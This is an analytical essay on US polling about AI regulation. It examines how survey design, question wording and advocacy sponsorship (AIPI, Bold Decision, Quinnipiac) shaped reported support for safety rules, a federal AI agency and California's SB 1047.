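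Each respondent compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals, three pairs each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three pairs, they read a short account of the benefits and risks of AI in that field. The proposals varied in three ways: whether they aimed to protect people's safety or strengthen innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated both on a scale from 1 to 7.

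The main measure is the marginal mean, the share of times that people chose a proposal with a given feature, averaged over all its other features. A feature that made no difference would score 50%. Across the seven countries, safety scored about 56% and innovation about 44%, a difference of 12 points. This understates the preference because the two proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs, and those choices could not show a preference for safety. When one proposal stressed safety and the other innovation, respondents must have picked the safety-focused one about 60% of the time. Government authority scored only about 3 points higher than authority for technology firms, and international rules scored higher than national ones by a similar margin.

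Americans, along with Britons and Germans, were among the strongest supporters of safety, and they also preferred government authority. They had no clear preference between national and international rules, although the overall result across the seven countries favoured international rules. Asked beforehand whether AI requires regulation, Americans averaged 5.4 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.3 for all seven countries.

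The preference for government over firms looks fragile in the combined data. It was about 4 points stronger in the second set of comparisons than in the first, and about 3 points stronger in the third. Since the average preference was only about 3 points, it must have been close to zero in the first set. The researchers randomised the order of the topics, so the topics do not explain the change. Perhaps many people had no view when they began and formed one as they went along. The workplace comparisons also showed no clear preference for government, although workplaces are where a civilian AI agency would probably do much of its work.

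More than two in five Americans in the sample failed a demanding attention check. When Lundgren and Tallberg excluded everyone who failed, in all seven countries, the preferences became slightly stronger, so careless answers do not seem to explain them. The wording is a more serious limit on the survey as evidence about creating an agency, because "government authorities" could mean Congress or an existing department. Respondents also had to choose between two forms of regulation and could not choose no regulation.

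### When the question names a cost

A simpler method is to state the trade-off in the question. In a survey conducted on 24–27 September 2026 and reported in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults and had a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). In the same poll, 81% put safety before innovation.

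Slower development was not much of a deterrent, because nearly eight in ten respondents wanted AI companies to slow down or stop anyway. They presumably saw it as a further reason to say yes. A trade-off that most people would dislike, such as higher taxes or falling behind China, would have been a harder test. In the same poll, 69% considered it important to stay ahead of China, but Claims Journal notes that the results do not show how people rank that goal against safety.

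It is also unclear whom respondents expected to set or check the standards, since "independent" could describe a federal agency or a private laboratory. The difference mattered two days after the interviews ended, when Trump announced that technology executives had agreed to voluntary measures, including third-party safety assessments, in place of new federal rules. The 86% is evidence that people oppose leaving safety standards voluntary, but it does not show that they want a federal agency to enforce them.

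### The case for and against informing respondents

The main reason to brief respondents is that many know little about AI. In the Maryland programme's 2025 survey, 31% said they had read or heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI, even though they had just read a description of them. A briefing gives such people a specific proposal to judge. It also lets pollsters see which objections people find persuasive, which they can't learn from a bare question about an agency.

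The drawback is that the organisers choose the information. Three of the Maryland arguments for testing cited specific cases: a program that had wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, insurers' programs that had rejected valid medical claims, and a bank loan program that had turned down minorities, older people and women more often than human loan officers would. None of the five arguments against testing cited a specific case of regulation doing damage. In 2024, 54% of respondents found the fraud argument very convincing, and 54% said the same of the insurance argument. No argument against testing got more than 26%. The opposing arguments may be weaker, and examples did not always help, since the argument about biased loans got 39%, slightly less than either of the two arguments for testing that cited no case. Still, stories of people losing wages or medical cover probably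 strengthened the case for testing. Expert reviewers can correct false statements, but it is harder for them to make both sets of arguments equally vivid.

The briefing also made respondents less representative of the public. The sample may match the population in age, income and party, but most Americans have not spent 20 minutes reading balanced arguments about AI. The 74% is therefore best read as an estimate of what registered voters might think after considering both sides. It is a poor forecast of how they would respond to a real bill, when each party's politicians would be telling them what to think and they might hear only one side. Withholding the briefing from a random half of the sample would have shown how much it changed respondents' answers.

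Another problem is that people have different things in mind when they answer questions about "AI". Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes a survey of 500 US adults on 30 October 2025 that repeated an Ipsos question on whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. Overall, 50% agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked people what they had pictured. Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT, while others mentioned search engines, fitness trackers, medical tools or something futuristic. Among those who considered only how AI affected them personally, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who also considered its effects on society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

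Second Raven goes too far in concluding that people's answers depended entirely on what they had in mind. Someone who already dislikes AI may be more likely to mention lost jobs and surveillance when an interviewer asks for reasons. The survey also didn't ask about an agency. Still, the difference is large, and it is relevant to the Maryland results. The programme listed loans, hiring and insurance claims, which made clear which AI programs it proposed to test. The list also directed attention to AI's effects on society, a focus associated with more negative views in Second Raven's interviews. The agency proposal covered AI programs in general, so even after the briefing, two people who favoured it may have had quite different technologies in mind.

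## Polls made to influence lawmakers, and the dispute over them

Advocacy groups also commission polls on AI to influence how legislators vote. The most active is probably AIPI, whose July 2023 poll found 56% support for a federal agency. Its national polls are mostly about safety rules and reviews, but in the 2024 fight over a California bill, rival groups polled on a specific regulator.

### The AI Policy Institute's aims and methods

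Daniel Colson founded the AI Policy Institute to advocate for policies against catastrophic risks from AI. In *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, the institute says its role is to "gauge and shape public opinion" and to recommend legislation. It planned to use polls to establish itself as an expert on AI policy and thereby build relationships with lawmakers. In September 2023 it graded the leading AI proposals on how well they matched a YouGov survey of 1,118 voters, according to Axios' *How AI policy aligns with what voters want* (2023). The criteria included how well a proposal discouraged high-risk deployment, which is one of the institute's own priorities.

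These aims don't make the poll numbers wrong. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) had YouGov repeat some of its questions with identical wording, and AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes the two sets of results as close. This is some reassurance about who answers AIPI's surveys, but it doesn't show whether the questions are fair, because the wording was the same.

In June 2024 AIPI surveyed 1,481 voters, and 80% preferred to let companies release new models only after a government oversight board had certified that they had accounted for extreme risks. Support was 84% among Democrats and 76% among Republicans. AIPI also reported that 24% preferred to let companies regulate themselves. AIPI described the question as forcing voters to choose among approaches, but the two figures add up to 104%, so they cannot both be shares of a single choice.

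In January 2025, AIPI asked 1,228 people about nearly the same certification policy. *AIPI Toplines* (2025), its list of questions and results, shows that respondents compared two approaches at a time, so each approach has more than one score. The 2024 figures probably came from similar comparisons, or from questions about each approach in turn. AIPI repeated the comparisons in June 2026 with 1,007 likely voters, and *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the results.

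| Choice offered | January 2025 (%) | June 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements or no regulation | 73–7 | 78–8 |
| Safety requirements or a temporary ban on more powerful AI | 58–20 | 66–21 |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 48–18 | 63–17 |

The 73% who chose safety requirements in 2025 were choosing between those and no regulation. When the alternative was a ban, 58% chose the same policy. The rise to 78% in 2026 does not show growing support for a regulator, because AIPI had dropped the oversight board from the question. Companies would still have to build in safeguards, but the question no longer specified who would check them.

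*Voters like the Senate’s AI ‘road map,’ with an asterisk* (Robertson, 2024) reported that more than a third of people in the June 2024 poll did not know whether they supported the Senate's AI plan, even after hearing what was in it. Just over half of respondents supported federal funding for safety tests, including nearly three-quarters of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans. The parties differed by more than 30 points on funding tests and by 8 points on requiring certification. Robertson notes that the plan came from the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, which may have put Republicans off. Some Republicans may also want companies tested without wanting the federal government to pay for it.

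### The 2026 polls

In January 2026 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) surveyed 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts, and in February it surveyed 3,969 in eight states where elections were likely to be close. In both polls 81% preferred "regulatory guardrails" to no regulation. AIPI's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes the head of government affairs at its sister advocacy group, the AI Policy Network, who concluded that Congress should legislate now.

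A more widely reported figure came from the June 2026 poll, in which 68% preferred a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release. Another 20% preferred "light-touch oversight", under which the government would rely mostly on companies' own tests and step in mainly after problems occurred. Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reported that 68% "would support" the review and left out the alternative. In this case the omission did little harm, because when the same poll presented an argument on each side and asked people about a formal review on its own, 65% supported it and 19% opposed it.

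Support tended to be lower when the alternative was less extreme. Binding standards were preferred by 78% of respondents when the alternative was no regulation, but government-led standards were preferred by 62% when the alternative was standards that companies would set and check themselves. The 62% figure is more useful for judging support for a federal agency, because respondents were choosing whether the federal government should set standards and evaluate companies against them. The highest results are the least informative. For example, 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed, but the statement combined two claims and respondents read no argument against either.

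The AI Policy Institute's summary of the June poll also makes Republican support look firmer than it was. *The AI Safety Majority* titles one chart as showing every oversight measure above 65% among Republicans, but the chart omits government-led standards (61%) and international coordination on standards (49%). The text gives the widest gap between the parties as 11 points, on export controls, but the institute's own toplines show gaps of 12 points on the formal review and 17 on preferring a ban to no regulation. Majorities of Republicans still favoured nearly everything on the list.

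### Three polls on one California bill

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety precautions and made them liable for catastrophic harm if they did not. The bill applied to developers spending more than $100 million to train a model, which was above the estimated cost of any model known at the time, according to The American Prospect. It would also have created a state AI regulator, named the Frontier Model Division in early versions.

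Three online polls conducted within ten weeks, each of about 1,000 Californians, described SB 1047 in very different ways. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI)'s *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gives the July poll's questions. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reports an August poll by Bold Decision that the California Chamber of Commerce publicised. AIPI agreed the wording of the September poll with Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI, and published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

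| | AIPI, July | Bold Decision, August | AIPI and Ball, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bill would do | Require developers to "conduct safety tests"; create liability for catastrophic harm | "create a new California state regulatory agency"; fine "small startup companies" | Require safety protocols and audits; "create a new state board"; let the attorney general sue |
| Argument for it | Future AI could aid cyberattacks and biological weapons | None | Same as in July |
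| Argument against it | Red tape; companies leaving; harm to small and open-source developers | Companies, investment and jobs leaving | Power concentrated in the AI industry; harm to open-source AI |
| Main omission | The new regulator | The bill's purpose and its $100 million threshold | The cost to companies and jobs |
| For–against (%) | 59–20 | 28–46 | 62–25 |

Net support was 39 points in July, −18 in August and 37 in September. Opinion is very unlikely to have swung that far and back so quickly, so the wording of the August poll must account for most of the difference.

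Bold Decision's respondents read that AI could bring $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs to California within five years, and then that startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not implement "orders from state bureaucrats". They read nothing about what the bill was meant to prevent. Wiener called the survey a "push poll" about "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's language, and cited the bill's financial penalties. The penalties were real, but a small startup would not have been spending $100 million on training. Even with this wording, less than half of respondents opposed the bill, and 26% were neutral.

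Support was probably low in August because the question mentioned fines and lost jobs and did not give the case for the bill. The mention of a new regulator cannot explain the result, because the September question also mentioned one and 62% still supported the bill. Opponents of a federal agency would probably describe it in much the same terms as the August question.

Ball's involvement makes the September poll the best of the three, but its wording still reflected a choice of which arguments to include. The first question based the case against the bill on open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify, and left out business groups' worries about costs and jobs. The open-source objection was a serious one at the time. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that many critics expected the bill to damage open development, while Wiener thought its thresholds and amendments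 would protect it. The supporters' argument also came last, which may have helped it slightly.

Support was weaker in later questions in the same poll. After fuller arguments, 54% of respondents agreed more with the bill's supporters and 28% with its opponents. When respondents also learned which public figures and organisations were on each side, the split was 48% to 33%. Among Democrats, 68% had supported the bill at first, but 50% sided with its supporters after seeing the names. For Republicans the figures were 53% and 47%. The named opponents included Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic former House speaker, and the named supporters included Elon Musk. The results suggest that endorsements could move many people on an issue they have thought little about, although siding with a bill's supporters isn't quite the same as supporting the bill.

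### Safety rules and the body that enforces them

The July poll's main question did not mention the Frontier Model Division, but a later question did. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) found that 74% supported the bill's safety measures and 5% opposed them, while 53% supported the new division and 13% opposed it. Among Republicans, 66% supported the measures and 36% supported the division, with 23% opposed to the division and 41% unsure. The division had the least support of the eight parts of the bill that AIPI tested, both overall and among Republicans.

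Much of this drop reflected uncertainty. Respondents learned only that the division would "oversee developer compliance with AI safety requirements". In early August, the AI Policy Institute gave another 1,000 California voters arguments from both sides and then asked whether the division should stay in the bill. Of these voters, 56% wanted to keep it and 16% wanted to remove it. The institute's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* used this result to oppose amendments that the AI company Anthropic had proposed.

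AIPI's federal polls found a similar gap. In the House districts polled in January 2026, 76% supported and 10% opposed a bill to require safety tests before release. Making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) permanent by law had 49% support and 23% opposition, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026). CAISI is a small federal office that tests models and writes voluntary guidelines. By June, 71% supported and 13% opposed the tests, while 64% supported and 17% opposed making CAISI permanent, so the gap in support had shrunk from 27 points to 7.

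The June question about CAISI included a reason to act. Respondents read that the office existed only by executive action, so a future administration could weaken or abolish it, and that it had recently agreed with several major AI companies to test their most advanced models. The samples also differed, and Trump had signed the executive order on voluntary reviews between the two polls. The 15-point rise in support for CAISI is well beyond the combined margin of error of about 5 points, but the polls don't show how much each of these factors contributed. The results suggest that people are more willing to support a public body when they know what it does. CAISI has no power to make or enforce rules, so support for keeping it is a weaker commitment than support for a regulator.

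### From California to Washington

California is more Democratic than the country, so support there probably overstates national support for a similar federal bill. A state bill also raises the question of which level of government should act. Bold Decision found that 51% thought AI policy was best handled federally and 25% preferred the states, though respondents had just read about "state bureaucrats". In the September poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did nothing, and 34% thought only the federal government should regulate AI. Some opponents of SB 1047 may therefore have wanted a federal agency, and some supporters may have seen a state board as second best. The California results are better evidence of how wording changes support for a regulator than of how many Americans would support a national one.

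### What campaigners and critics made of the numbers

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, publicised AIPI's July survey while the bill was in the legislature. In *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024), the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, argued that the data confirmed that a "disinformation effort" against the bill had had little effect. A single poll could not show that, since there was no earlier result from the same question to compare it with. In August, Colson called AIPI's results an "undeniable public mandate" for the stricter version of the bill.

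The consumer group Public Citizen collected dozens of poll results in a 2026 memo, *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn't Buying It*. The memo included the 56% who supported a federal agency in AIPI's 2023 poll, but left out the 30% who were unsure and Monmouth's finding that 41% were opposed. It also cited the 73% who preferred certification in January 2025 without mentioning that the alternative was no regulation. The figures are accurate, but a legislator who read only the memo would think support was more settled than it is.

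Some groups aim their polls at individual lawmakers. In June 2026 the Tech Oversight Project released surveys of the districts of Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, whose bill would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models. It published the results as *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026). Lawmakers seem to have relied less on polling in their own arguments for a federal agency. Lieu and Bennet's office mainly cited speed, expertise and the example of existing regulators.

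In 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, criticised an AI survey by the Democratic-aligned firm Blue Rose Research. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* objected that the survey made respondents choose between helping workers and letting technology companies profit while eliminating jobs, as if no policy could help both workers and companies. It also criticised the firm for using loaded language before measuring people's views.

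ITIF did not mention AIPI, but its complaint about false choices applies to some of AIPI's questions. In a June 2024 poll that Time reported, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving "as fast as possible" to be first to get extremely powerful AI. Few people would defend the second option in those words, and many positions lie between the two. The objection is much weaker against AIPI's questions that presented a single policy with arguments for and against it. Even on those questions, between 59% and 71% of respondents in June 2026 supported government testing, formal review or mandatory safety tests.

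### Whether the support affects votes

A more general objection is that people support AI regulation when a pollster asks but do not care enough to vote on it. In AIPI's July 2024 poll, 47% of Californians said their state representative's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote, 38% said it would make them more likely to vote for the representative, and 16% said it would make them more likely to vote against. Among Republicans, 30% were more likely to vote for and 25% against, so a Republican legislator had little to gain from supporting the bill. The 38% figure probably overstates the effect on a real election, since respondents were thinking about one bill and elections involve many issues.

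The AI Policy Institute had reported a much stronger result that January, when 76% of 1,021 voters nationally preferred a candidate who supported regulating AI to one who favoured a hands-off approach. But the question described the candidates only by their AI policy and gave voters no option to say it didn't matter. In *Voters Prefer Candidates Who Want to Regulate AI*, the institute acknowledges that AI was less salient than other issues. In the same poll, 73% expected AI to become a more salient issue for them, and in June 2026, 74% expected it to become a more important political issue. Neither question measured how much AI mattered to people's votes at the time.

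In July, 52% of Californians wanted Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047 if it passed, and 14% wanted a veto. Newsom still vetoed the bill and convened a group of experts to develop alternatives, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office.
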